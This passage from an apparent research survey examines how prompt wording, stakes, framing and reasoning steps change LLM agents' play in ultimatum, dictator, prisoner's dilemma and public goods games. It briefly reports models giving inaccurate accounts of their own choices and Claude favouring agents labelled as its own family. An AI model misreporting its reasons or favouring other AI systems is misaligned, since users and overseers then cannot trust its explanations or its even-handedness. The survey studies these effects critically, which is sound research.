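| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | −5.5 | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | −13.2 | 36.3% |

Four of the models became less generous as the stakes rose, Gemma became more generous, and GPT-5 mini hardly changed.

Two models offered more than half on average, although neither self-interest nor a preference for equality is a reason to do so. In their explanations, they mostly treated rejection as the main danger. Mistral, for example, advised a person to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI. An agent that cared only about the total payoff might do this to avoid a rejection. For a user who wants money, this is bad advice, because people rarely reject an equal split and offering more barely reduces the risk. Araujo and Uhlig suspect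 that training models to be helpful has made them too polite, but they didn't compare models with and without that training.

In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) tested ten models with sums from 20 to 200,000 rupees. They reused the instructions from an experiment in Indian villages, where proposers offered a smaller share as the stakes rose. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro's offers fell steadily in the same way. Average offers ranged from 2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 45% for GPT-5.1, compared with 19% for the villagers.

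The villagers' offer of 19% is less than half of what proposers usually offer, probably in part because of the instructions. The instructions explain that a responder who wants money should accept anything, and that a proposer who expects this should offer as little as possible. The original experimenters wanted low offers so they could see how responders reacted. As a prompt for a language model, the same text effectively recommends being selfish, so these results don't measure default behavior.

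The recommendation also complicates the comparison between games. Five of the ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, gave more as dictators than they offered as proposers, although only a proposer's offer can be rejected. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models did not distinguish the two games. However, the case for a low offer is much longer in the ultimatum instructions than in the dictator instructions, so a model that simply followed the text might offer less in the ultimatum game.

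Small additions to the prompt also changed the offers. Telling the agent that it already owned 493 rupees lowered offers on nine of the ten models, though wealth made no clear difference among the villagers. Adding the sentence "Respond as if you are human" near the end raised offers on seven models. The prompt already opened with nearly the same request, so repetition alone seems to have made these agents more generous.

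### Tiny payoffs and reversed personas

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the same model play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. The prompt presented the game as a criminal interrogation with penalties to minimize. If both players chose Option A, each received a penalty of 6, and if both chose Option B, each received 2. If they chose differently, the one who chose A received no penalty and the other received 10. B was therefore the cooperative choice. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten different factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, without otherwise changing the game, and wrote the prompt in five languages. The five models tested made 200,000 decisions in total.

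Each agent also received a one-line persona, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". The last two columns of the table give the cooperation rate with the cooperative persona minus the rate with the selfish one, in percentage points.

| Model | Lowest and highest cooperation across the ten scales | Persona effect, no penalty above 1 | Persona effect, larger penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
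| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37%, 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44%, 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68%, 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40%, 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27%, 91% | −44 | −30 |

All five models' rates changed with the scale, and they changed most among the smallest penalties. The rates often moved in opposite directions, so the average across models varied by only 15 points, while Grok's rate varied by 64.

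Even more strangely, agents on every model cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish when no penalty was above 1. Agents on Qwen and Grok also did so at the larger scales. Han and colleagues suggest that the developers' training may explain the reversal on those two models.

A simpler possibility is that some of the models mistook the penalties for rewards. Choosing B would then earn 10 instead of 6 against a player who chooses A, and 2 instead of 0 against a player who chooses B. The game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but B would be the selfish choice, and the best joint outcome would be for both players to choose A and get 6 each. A selfish agent that made this mistake would choose B, and the researchers would record it as cooperating.

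The Arabic and Chinese prompts make the mistake easy because they list penalties but tell the agent to maximize its reward. If misreading explains the reversal, the reversal should be strongest in those two languages. Misreading alone would not explain why Claude and Gemini reversed only when the numbers were small. Han and colleagues checked that their program scored the moves correctly, but they acknowledge that this doesn't test whether the models understood the game.

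The faulty prompts also limit what the experiment can show about language. The most cooperative language differed from model to model, and within each model the effect of scale was about twice as large in some languages as in others. Han and colleagues therefore treat the five language versions as five different prompts and make no claims about culture. For four of the five models, scale had the largest effect in English, so the faulty translations can't explain the whole effect.

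### Who the other player is

Araujo and Uhlig also varied the players. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the responder was either a person or another AI. On average, four of the six models offered more to people than to AIs. Gemma offered people about 24 points less than it offered AIs.

The effects of these factors depended on the stakes. According to the fitted regression, DeepSeek playing for itself offered another AI 54% of $10 but only 6% of $10,000, while it offered a person half at every amount. A higher offer to a person could still be selfish, because people reject low offers more often than a payoff-maximizing program would. A dictator game with the same two descriptions would separate generosity from attempts to avoid rejection.

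Whose money was at stake had the largest effect. Llama 3.3 70B offered another AI about 92% of $10 when it played for itself, but advised a person to offer about 20%. But only the advice prompts open by asking for help with "an economic problem", a phrase that could itself steer a model towards textbook economics. Repeating the experiment without the phrase would show how much of the 72-point drop came from representing a person.

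A description of the recipient's circumstances can change dictators' choices as well. In *Prompting Fairness*, Henry (2024) ran 101 rounds with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and in most of them the model played a dictator dividing $100. It gave $50 every time until the prompt assigned it a character and described the recipient. The two characters, an HR executive and a rancher, each played ten rounds with a recipient in need and ten with a millionaire.

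The executive gave the needy recipient $50 every time, and the rancher gave more than $50 only twice. The executive gave the millionaire less than $50 in six rounds, and the rancher did so in eight. Henry compares this to how people consider a recipient's identity when deciding how much to give. The Fehr-Schmidt formula can't explain this difference because it counts only payoffs in the game, not the players' other wealth. The samples are small, and the ten rounds aren't independent because the prompts included the history of earlier rounds.

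The model's account of its choices was unreliable. When Henry asked, both characters said that the millionaire's wealth had not affected their decisions. The executive said that the other recipient's need had affected the amount in every round, even though it gave the same $50 as before.

Labels can also matter when both players are AIs. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, put Claude Opus 4.8 in a simulated workplace where it could give resources to another agent. The researchers varied the other agent's model and its label independently, and only the label made a clear difference. Claude shared 51% of the time when the agent was GPT-5.5 labeled as Opus 4.8, but only 15% of the time when it was Opus 4.8 labeled as GPT-5.5.

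Across the study's seven settings, Claude and Gemini were on average more helpful to agents labeled as their own family, and Grok was less helpful to other Groks. A researcher who describes the other player in Claude's rules as "another instance of Claude" may therefore see more sharing than one who writes "another AI model", even if the game is otherwise the same. Agents may share even more with a player described as human. Cassel and colleagues cite an earlier trust-game study in which most agents sent less money to AIs than to humans.

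### Labels, order and stories

"Cooperate" and "defect" are convenient names for moves, but they also convey approval and blame. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) gives an extreme example of loaded wording. One prompt describes the game as a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the moves "Cooperate" and "Defect". The other has the same payoffs, but its moves are to cooperate fairly with the other person or to exploit them for personal gain. Both prompts instruct the agent to maximize its points.

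The second prompt also drops the name of the game and calls the other player a person, so a researcher couldn't attribute a difference in play to the labels alone. Even when the labels are neutral, the rest of the prompt may not be. Han and colleagues called the moves Option A and Option B but kept the interrogation story that most textbooks use to introduce the prisoner's dilemma.

The order of the options is easier to deal with. Suppose a model would cooperate half the time, but whichever option comes first gains 10 percentage points. An experimenter who always lists cooperation first will measure 60% cooperation. Listing it first in half of the prompts gives an average of 50%, and comparing the two halves shows the size of the bias. Phelps and Russell varied the order this way when they tested their role texts.

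Stories have larger effects. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 scenarios generated from a catalogue of AI risks, each built on one of six simple games. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defense minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or accelerate their deployment while a rival makes the same decision. The story ranks the outcomes in words, for example by calling one the minister's worst case. A mechanical check confirmed that nearly all the scenarios had the payoff structure of the intended game.

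On average, the 15 models cooperated in 47% of the 490 prisoner's dilemmas, which were told as stories. When Cobben and colleagues gave models only the payoffs, the models defected, which is the equilibrium choice, about 91% of the time. Adding a story therefore made cooperation several times more common. The effect was not universal, as Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in 98% of the stories and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. The stories also involve arms races and other dangers, so models may have considered harm to outsiders who don't appear in the payoff table.

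The kind of story used to present a game also affects cooperation. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) compares a business setting with one in which friends share something, using three models and four games with fixed payoffs. The friendly setting raised cooperation by 31 percentage points, a figure based on rates that the study reconstructed from earlier publications. In its prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 5 each, but if only one player defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 2. The total is then 12 instead of 10, so an agent that wanted the highest total should defect against a partner it expected to cooperate. More cooperation in this game therefore doesn't necessarily mean more concern for total welfare.

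### Recalling the game

These games appear in many textbooks and papers, so a model may recognize one and repeat a familiar answer. It could then look fair because proposers in published experiments usually offer 40% or 50%, or selfish because the textbook solution is to offer almost nothing.

DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning is direct evidence that it recognized the ultimatum game. Polachek and colleagues' prompt never names the game, but in one of the published examples the model called it "this ultimatum game", recalled that people reject low offers out of fairness, and estimated that proposers in experiments tend to offer 30% to 40%. Araujo and Uhlig think that copying from the literature played little or no part in their own results, because they see no sign of it in the models' explanations. That is weak evidence, since a model can use what it has learned without mentioning it.

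Removing the name and relabeling the moves, as Wang and colleagues did for their fair agent, makes recall less likely but can't rule it out. A better test is to change the rules so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) did this by adding a turn to the ultimatum game. With three turns, the second player can make the final proposal, and the first has to accept it or leave both with nothing. This shifts the bargaining power to the second player. GPT-4 played close to the game-theoretic optimum in the usual version, but didn't fully adapt to the longer one. A current model might well adapt, but the test would still be informative.

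The drawback of rewording a game is that a new story brings its own associations. If an agent cooperates less after a researcher turns the prisoner's dilemma into a price war, the researcher can't tell whether the change comes from the model failing to recall the game or from its association of firms with competition. Using several unrelated stories helps, because a shift that appears in all of them is less likely to come from any one story. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) takes a similar approach, running one payoff matrix in standard, moralized and risk-focused wording and testing each pair of wordings for differences in cooperation and average payoff.

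### Misreading the rules

An agent that misunderstands the payoffs can look generous or selfish by accident. The models' explanations contain some signs of misunderstanding. Araujo and Uhlig found models calling the ultimatum game "zero-sum", although a rejection leaves both players with nothing. They also found models recommending tit-for-tat in a game with only one round. They list as another mistake the claim that a very generous split is a Nash equilibrium, but that claim can be correct. If the responder would reject anything less, the proposer can't do better by offering less. Economists set such equilibria aside because the threat to reject isn't credible.

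A comprehension quiz tests understanding more directly. For the game that Han and colleagues used, the questions might include what each player receives if the agent chooses B and the other chooses A, and whether the agent should prefer a penalty of 2 or 10. A model that mistook penalties for rewards would get the second question wrong, even if it could look up every number in the table. Asking which move gives the agent a better result when the other player's move is fixed would test whether the model can use the numbers. Araujo and Uhlig write that Fontana, Pierri and Aiello proposed prompts of this kind in 2024 to make sure that models understand the rules.

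The quiz can also change how the agent plays. Working out that defection has a higher payoff just before choosing may make the agent more likely to defect. Giving the quiz in a separate session avoids this, but then a pass doesn't guarantee that the model read the rules correctly during the game. Running the game both with and without a quiz beforehand would show whether the quiz changes play. Failing the quiz doesn't always mean that a model will play unlike people. In one version of the centipede game, GPT-5.4 Mini came closest to human play despite failing a basic question about the game.

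### One payoff table, three descriptions

In this example of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. None of the prompts below states a motive.

| Description | Wording | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Two players each choose J or K, and the prompt lists the points | Mostly defection |
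| Business deal | Two firms each keep an agreed price or undercut it, with profits in place of points | Less cooperation than in a story about friends, but possibly more than with bare payoffs |
| Textbook | "You are playing a Prisoner's Dilemma", with the moves Cooperate and Defect | Play that follows the textbook if the model relies on recall, with the labels pulling the other way |

The neutral prediction rests on the bare-payoff result from Cobben and colleagues. It won't hold for every model, because GPT-4 cooperated in 92% of opening rounds in Mei and colleagues' games, though those games were repeated. The 31-point gap for the business deal applies only to the comparison with friends, and no experiment described here compares a business story with neutral letters. A model may also identify a price agreement as illegal collusion and refuse to take part.

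An agent's behavior is hardest to predict in the textbook prisoner's dilemma. A model that recalls the standard analysis of a single round should defect, but the label "Defect" makes that choice sound wrong. Changing one payoff can help show which influence is stronger. If a player who defects against a cooperator gets 2 instead of 5, defection is no longer always better. A selfish player who expects the other to cooperate with probability p gets 3p on average from cooperating and 2p + (1 − p) from defecting, so cooperating is better when p is above one half. An agent that still defects because "defection is the dominant strategy in a prisoner's dilemma" is relying on the game's name instead of the payoffs.

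The same three prompts can also test whether an agent follows an instructed motive. If the payoffs stay as they were and each prompt adds the sentence "You only care about your own payoff", an agent that follows the instruction should defect in all three. If it cooperates more in one version than in the others, the description is interfering with the instruction.

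## Asking the agent to reason, take perspectives or report feelings

A prompt can also make the agent write before it moves, for example by having it work out the payoffs, predict the other player's choice, imagine everyone acting as it does, or rate its own feelings. A language model produces each word from all the text before it, so whatever the agent writes becomes part of the input for its move. An agent that has just written "I gain 2 points by defecting" may well choose differently from one that has just written "my partner has trusted me twice".

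Asking an agent to reason, take perspectives or report feelings seems to bring its play closer to human norms in some experiments and make it more selfish in others.

### Working out the payoffs

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) takes its title from a 2012 study by David Rand and colleagues. In that study, people who decided quickly in a public goods game cooperated more than people who took their time. Psychologists still dispute whether this means generosity is intuitive and selfishness takes thought. Li and Shirado wanted to know whether language models show the same pattern.

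GPT-4o played one round with three other players. Each player had 100 points and could contribute all of them or none, and the game doubled the contributions and split them equally among the four. A player who contributes therefore loses 50 points and gives the other three 50 each. An agent should contribute if it values a point for another player more than a third as much as a point for itself. The prompt didn't state a motive.

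GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. When it had to write out five or six reasoning steps first, contributions fell by about 60%. They didn't recover with more steps, and with 15 it contributed in 33 trials.

In a separate test, GPT-4o gave an answer and was then told, "Reflect on your previous response. Consider the outcomes and respond again." This lowered contributions by about 58%. However, a request to respond again may imply that the first answer was wrong, and a model that nearly always contributes can only change its answer by contributing less. The test lacked a control that asked GPT-4o to answer again without mentioning reflection, which would show how much of the drop came from thinking about the outcomes.

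GPT-4o generated the content of the reasoning steps itself. In the one trial that Li and Shirado describe, it clarified the objective, analyzed cooperation and then defection, compared the outcomes, and then considered uncertainty and made sure of its self-interest. The prompt did not instruct it to protect its self-interest, but did state that trust and future interaction were uncertain. That uncertainty is a reason for caution, which a model may overlook until it has to list reasons.

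Reasoning doesn't always have this effect. In *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, Leng and Yuan (2023) had models play dictator games with two fixed options, with and without a request to reason step by step. GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B were more prosocial when asked to reason, while Llama 3 70B was more self-interested. Part of the difference from Li and Shirado's result may be due to the game, because contributors to a public good have to worry about free riders, which a dictator game doesn't have.

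### Models trained to reason

Developers train some models to write long chains of reasoning without being asked. Li and Shirado compared four such models with closely related models that answer directly, in 100 trials per game. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player could keep 100 points or give them to the other player, who received double. In each cell below, the figure for the model without reasoning comes first.

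| Models compared | Average gift as dictator | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Contribution to the public good |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 50%, 42% | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 47%, 30% | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 49%, 28% | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 41%, 32% | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% |

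The reasoning version was less generous in every comparison, but the size of the drop varied widely. Claude is the cleanest test because Li and Shirado used the same model and only switched its thinking on. In the other pairs, the two models also differ in training, so reasoning may not be the only cause. With thinking on, Claude gave less in the dictator game, but its cooperation barely fell in the two games where the reasoning counterparts of GPT-4o and Gemini stopped cooperating almost entirely.

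The results for punishment are less consistent. The o1 model paid to punish an unfair stranger in 59% of trials, compared with 98% for GPT-4o. But as a responder in the ultimatum game, DeepSeek-R1 demanded an average minimum of 22 points out of 100, compared with 10 for DeepSeek-V3. In the Fehr-Schmidt formula, those minimums correspond to values of α, the dislike of being behind, of about 0.39 and 0.13. R1 also gave less than V3 as a dictator. So reasoning seems to have made the DeepSeek agent both less generous and more likely to reject low offers, whereas a simple payoff maximizer would accept any positive offer.

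Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 agents together in groups of four for ten rounds. The o1 agents earned more by free riding on the GPT-4o agents, which then contributed less as the rounds went on. Groups of only GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of only o1 agents earned 740. These totals seem to leave out the points players could have kept, since a group that always cooperated would earn exactly 4,000 more than one that kept everything. With those points included, the totals would be 7,932 and 4,740, a smaller relative difference.

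Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar divide in a longer public goods game in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. Seven agents played 15 rounds, and each received 20 tokens per round. Before contributing, each agent joined either a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another, or a group without this option. The prompts gave the rules and the recent history, but no goal.

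| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Choices of 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

People in the experiment that inspired this one contributed 18.3 tokens on average. All the models without built-in reasoning contributed more than all the reasoning models. Among the three o3-mini rows, however, contributions were highest at the highest effort setting. If reasoning itself caused selfishness, they should have been lowest there. This is weak evidence against the idea that more reasoning always makes an agent greedier, because the high setting, like o1-preview, was run only once, and it also produced more free riding than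 the lower settings.

To enforce cooperation, people punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the reverse. Rewarding someone costs 1 token and gives them 1, so the total stays the same. Punishing someone costs 1 token and takes 3 from them, which reduces the total by 4. An agent that gives weight to the total payoff therefore has a reason to prefer rewards, even if punishment is the better deterrent.

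### Reasoning with a stated motive

Unlike in the comparisons above, Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues (2025) told their agents what to care about. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, they varied both the motive and the reasoning in an ultimatum game over 10 dollars. The proposer could make up to five offers, and both players got nothing if the responder rejected them all. The prompt defined a greedy, a fair and a selfless person and told each agent which one it was. For instance, it defined a fair person as someone "willing to share equally".

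Before each move, both agents followed one of five procedures:

- They moved without any reasoning step.
- They thought "step-by-step", the usual chain-of-thought request.
- They described their own beliefs, desires and intentions.
- They described the other player's beliefs, desires and intentions.
- They described both players' beliefs, desires and intentions.

With nine pairs of motives, five procedures, six models and ten games for each combination, this came to 2,700 games.

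The proposer's prompt contains a contradiction because it tells every proposer, even a selfless one, "Your goal is to maximize your share of the money." All four reasoning requests then begin with "To achieve your goal", which may remind a selfless agent to maximize its share. In one transcript, a fair proposer on Llama 3.1 8B wrote that it wanted to maximize its share "while still being fair", and kept 7 dollars.

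The results for GPT-4o fit this worry. When both agents described each other's state of mind instead of thinking step by step, more of the money went to the responder. Selfless proposers' share fell from about 32% to about 5%, and greedy proposers' share fell from 58% to 50%. Because both players always used the same procedure, the experiment can't show whose thinking made the difference.

Yadav and colleagues scored the agents by how far their play fell from the range they expected for each motive. A fair player should split equally, for example, and a greedy proposer should keep at least 70%. They based these ranges loosely on earlier research and collected no data from people. Their regression compares the procedures across all the models and motives:

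- For proposers, chain-of-thought was the worst procedure. Describing the other player was the best, but it beat no reasoning at all by only about 2 cents on 10 dollars.
- For responders' acceptances, no reasoning was the worst procedure. Describing both players brought the accepted shares about 50 cents closer to the expected range than no reasoning did.

The paper's headline claim, that perspective-taking improves alignment with human norms, therefore has decent support for responders and almost none for proposers.

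A reasoning step could also prevent strange failures to reach a deal. When GPT-4o played without one, selfless proposers and greedy responders reached no deals in ten games, even though the proposer was supposed to give and the responder to take. Fair proposers and greedy responders reached a deal in three games out of ten. With any of the four reasoning procedures, both pairs reached a deal in every game. Some of the apparent improvement in alignment probably comes just from the model keeping track of its assigned preferences.

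### Predicting the other player

Asking an agent for a prediction is narrower than asking it to reason. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, introduced this request to fix a problem that arose when GPT-4 played ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes. In this game, two players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. If they choose the same option, the player who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. People often solve this game by taking turns.

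Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play against a simple program that alternated between two options. GPT-4 kept choosing the option it preferred instead of taking turns, so it matched the program only half the time. When they asked it to predict the program's next move, it got the pattern right from the fifth round, but it didn't use that knowledge when choosing its own moves.

Their solution, which they call social chain-of-thought, asks the agent two questions, first what move the other player will make and then what move to make given that prediction. With this prompt, GPT-4 began alternating in the fifth round and matched the program 80% of the time.

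They then tested the prompt on 195 people, who each played ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes and ten of a prisoner's dilemma against GPT-4. Game theory would predict that the prompt helps only in the Battle of the Sexes, where the best move depends on what the other player does, so predicting their move is useful. In a round of the prisoner's dilemma, a prediction shouldn't change a selfish player's move, because defecting always gives a higher payoff.

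The results roughly follow this logic. In the Battle of the Sexes, the players coordinated more often and people scored about 0.7 points more per round. In the prisoner's dilemma, joint cooperation rose slightly, but people's scores didn't detectably change. The small rise suggests that GPT-4 was not simply choosing its best reply, or that people responded to something else about its play. People were also more likely to think the prompted version was human.

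The wording of the second question may matter for agents that are supposed to be fair. *Position* (2024), a critique of tests that measure whether models understand other minds, includes a version that asks which option is "best to choose for you". An agent that takes this question literally should defect in a prisoner's dilemma. None of these experiments tried "Which option is fair, given this prediction?", which is just as short and might well get a different answer.

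### Asking what would happen if everyone did the same

Universalization is the moral test of imagining that everyone acts as you do. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) added it to the prompts in GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a resource for 12 months. In the fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch and then talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the stock collapses permanently.

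The five agents can safely catch half of the current stock, which is 10 tons each when the lake holds its full 100 tons. If they empty the lake in the first month, each gets 20 tons and nothing after that, whereas if each catches 10 tons a month, each gets 120 tons over the year. Even a purely selfish agent should hold back if it expects the others to do so.

Most of the models Piatti and colleagues tested in 2024 failed to sustain a shared resource. GPT-4o did best, and its groups sustained it for the full year in 53% of runs. Many smaller models destroyed it in the first month. The researchers attribute the failures mainly to the models' inability to work out the long-term effects of taking too much.

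Agents survived significantly longer when a sentence added to the prompt asked them to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way. But that sentence also told them how much each could take before the stock began to shrink. Any agent that had failed because it couldn't do the arithmetic now had the answer, so the improvement may have little to do with moral reasoning. Researchers could test these explanations separately by giving some agents only the safe amount and others only the question about everyone acting the same way.

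Later models need the universalization sentence less. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), groups running on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 kept the fishery going for all 12 months with or without it.

Telling one agent to be selfish still harmed a group that had learned to cooperate. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents fish together for three months, then added a newcomer told to maximize its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%. In at least one run, though, the newcomer took a large catch at first and then cut back after the others talked to it, so conversation can apparently restrain an agent told to ignore others' welfare.

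### Reporting a feeling

In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked agents to rate their emotions before deciding whether to punish someone. In each trial, one player divided 30 points with another, giving away between 10 and 15. The agent observed but took no part in the split, and had 10 points of its own. It could pay a set price of 0 to 9 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero, but gained nothing by doing so.

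This punishment never makes the two players more equal. After a 16–14 split it leaves them with 0 and 14, and even after a 20–10 split the gap stays at 10. An agent that punishes is therefore enforcing a rule about how people should behave, even though doing so lowers total welfare and can widen the gap between the players.

Liu and colleagues built 1,017 agents on each of four models and gave each agent the traits of a real participant. After seeing the split, the agent rated how pleasant and how intense its emotion was, each from −100 to 100. It then decided whether to punish and rated its emotion again. The researchers also ran the same trials without the ratings to see whether reporting emotion made a difference.

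Having to report an emotion roughly doubled the odds of punishing among people, which is enough to raise a punishment rate from 20% to 33%. According to the published coefficients, the odds also doubled for o3-mini, and rose about fivefold for DeepSeek-R1, elevenfold for DeepSeek-V3 and 170-fold for GPT-3.5. Reporting emotions also made the agents more willing to punish slightly unfair splits and less sensitive to the price of punishing.

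Liu and colleagues describe this as causal evidence that language models use emotion to guide moral decisions, but the experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that making a model write down an emotional rating changes what it does next. A model that rates a split at −70 has condemned it in writing, and punishing is consistent with that. Any other explicit judgment might have the same effect. As a control, the researchers had some human participants solve a small math problem on the same kind of grid, which didn't raise punishment, but they didn't run this control on the models. Asking the models to rate the split's fairness, without mentioning feelings, would be even more informative.

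The agents punished more than people did. They mostly accepted equal splits but punished almost any unequal one, even 16–14, while people punished more as the split became more unequal and less as the price of punishing rose. The two reasoning models responded more to the price than GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 did, and their overall pattern was closer to the human one.

### Whether the reasoning causes the choice

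Most of these experiments add or remove a step, which shows that the step changes how the agent plays but not that the agent acted for the reasons it wrote down. The extra text might instead affect play by bringing up certain words, delaying the answer, or making the game look like an exam question.

Leng and Yuan examined the content of agents' reasoning. In their framework, SUVA ("State-Understanding-Value-Action"), another model labels each sentence that an agent writes before choosing. A sentence might express self-interest, fairness or concern for total welfare, or just restate the rules. They then compared answers to identical prompts. In one case, GPT-4 could take 800 points and leave 400, or take 600 and leave 800. It chose the selfish option in 119 of 200 runs.

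Across the dictator games, mentioning total welfare raised the probability of the more generous choice by about 30 percentage points for the GPT and Llama 3 models. Mentioning self-interest lowered it by 15 to 25 points for the two GPT models. A statistical model given the payoffs and the values the agent had mentioned predicted GPT-4's choices with 98% accuracy, though the payoffs alone may predict many of those choices.

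Leng and Yuan argue that the link between values and choices is causal, since runs with the same prompt differ only through chance in the model's choice of words. They are partly right, because when the prompt is fixed, differences in reasoning do make some runs more likely than others to end in a generous choice. But runs that mention fairness also differ from the others in the rest of their wording. An answer that leans towards generosity in its first sentence will probably mention fairness later, and the mention itself may have no effect on the choice.

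The study's own example shows that a stated value can be only loosely related to a choice. The agent could take 400 and leave 200 for the other player, or take 200 and leave 600. It chose to take 200 because this "leans more towards equity". The choice was generous and gave the higher total, but it doubled the gap between the players. This counts as fairness talk followed by a prosocial choice under the study's definitions, but an agent that cared about equality and compared the gaps would have taken 400.

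The evidence from *Corrupted by Reasoning* is weaker because it comes from comparing different models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the agents' justifications, and found cooperative arguments 63 percentage points more often among agents that became more cooperative than among agents that increasingly defected. But the increasing defection came from o1-mini, which differs from the cooperative models in many ways besides its arguments. OpenAI also kept o1-mini's internal reasoning hidden, so the researchers classified an explanation that the model wrote on request.

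Sometimes the written reasoning does not determine the move. In one transcript from Yadav and colleagues, a selfless proposer on Llama 3.1 8B reasoned toward an equal split, wrote that it would offer 5 dollars, and then offered 2.

A better test would be to take an answer in which the agent argues for sharing, replace the argument with one for keeping the money, and let the model continue from there. If the agent then kept the money, that would show that the argument affects its choice, while sharing anyway would show that it doesn't. None of the experiments described here included this test.

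### Why the results seem to conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from the standard used to judge the agents. Li and Shirado treat less cooperation as a failure of social intelligence, but people don't always cooperate either. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o's cooperation rate is 95%, which is 48 points above the human average of 47%, while o1's is 16%, which is 31 points below it. Measured by distance from the human average, the reasoning version is closer to people than the non-reasoning version for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but not for DeepSeek. The comparison is rough because the human average covers games with very different payoffs, but it shows that an agent's behavior can become more like people's even as it becomes more selfish.

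In the dictator game, whether reasoning models give more like people than their non-reasoning counterparts do depends on the human data used for comparison. Adults in the six-country study gave away 43%, and o1 is the only one of the four reasoning models that comes closer to that figure than its counterpart. All four come closer to the 20% typical of earlier laboratory experiments.

Two studies of punishment may also have observed the same change and interpreted it differently. Li and Shirado found that o1 punished unfair strangers less often than GPT-4o did, which they saw as a retreat from enforcing norms. Liu and colleagues saw a more human balance between fairness and cost when reasoning models punished less readily at high prices.

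Some of the remaining differences depend on the game. Agents that think about consequences tend to choose whatever the payoffs reward, which is free riding in a one-shot public goods game, coordination in the Battle of the Sexes, and restraint when several agents fish the same lake for a year. GPT-4 and Mixtral were exceptions in dictator games, where they became more generous after reasoning even though generosity earned them nothing. Llama 3 70B became less generous in the same games, so the effect also depends on the model. A developer's "reasoning model" label is a poor guide to the effect, since Claude's cooperation changed little when its thinking was on.

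A stated motive probably limits the drift towards selfishness. When Yadav and colleagues told both players to be fair, every game ended in a deal, and no reasoning procedure gave proposers more than 54.5% of the money on any model. Wang and colleagues tested fair agents on students, and these agents also kept most of their agreements, even though a five-step decision prompt made them work out the payoff from defecting each time. Neither result is conclusive, because Wang and colleagues did not test a version without the steps, and an equal split is also the safest offer in an ultimatum game.

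Li and Shirado's public goods game would be a much harder test, because an agent earns more in it by abandoning fairness. Researchers could add "you also care about fairness" to the prompt and vary the number of reasoning steps from one to 15. If contributions stayed high at every number of steps, the stated motive would have kept its effect even when the agent reasoned longer. If contributions fell as before, anyone who wants a fair agent would need to repeat the motive within the reasoning steps or have the agent reason less.

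## Memory and reflection over repeated rounds

In a repeated game, an agent's only information about earlier rounds is what the program puts in its prompt. The program may leave out a betrayal, so that the agent can't retaliate for it, or repeat it in the prompt for each of the next 80 rounds. Whoever writes the program therefore influences how forgiving the agent is, perhaps without meaning to.

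### Ways to keep a record

The simplest record is a raw log of every past move and payoff, which gets longer each round. A sliding window keeps only the most recent rounds, and the number it keeps is the history length. A summary replaces the list with totals or a short description, which the program or the model can produce.

With retrieval, the program stores everything outside the prompt and brings back a few memories when the agent has to act. This design comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), which simulated characters' daily lives and picked memories by how recent, important and relevant they were. It also introduced reflection, because characters with only raw observations struggled to draw general conclusions. Two or three times a simulated day, a character wrote questions about its recent experience, gathered the memories relevant to each, and stored its conclusions as new memories.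 Later reflections could build on earlier ones, so one wrong conclusion about a neighbor could lead to several more.

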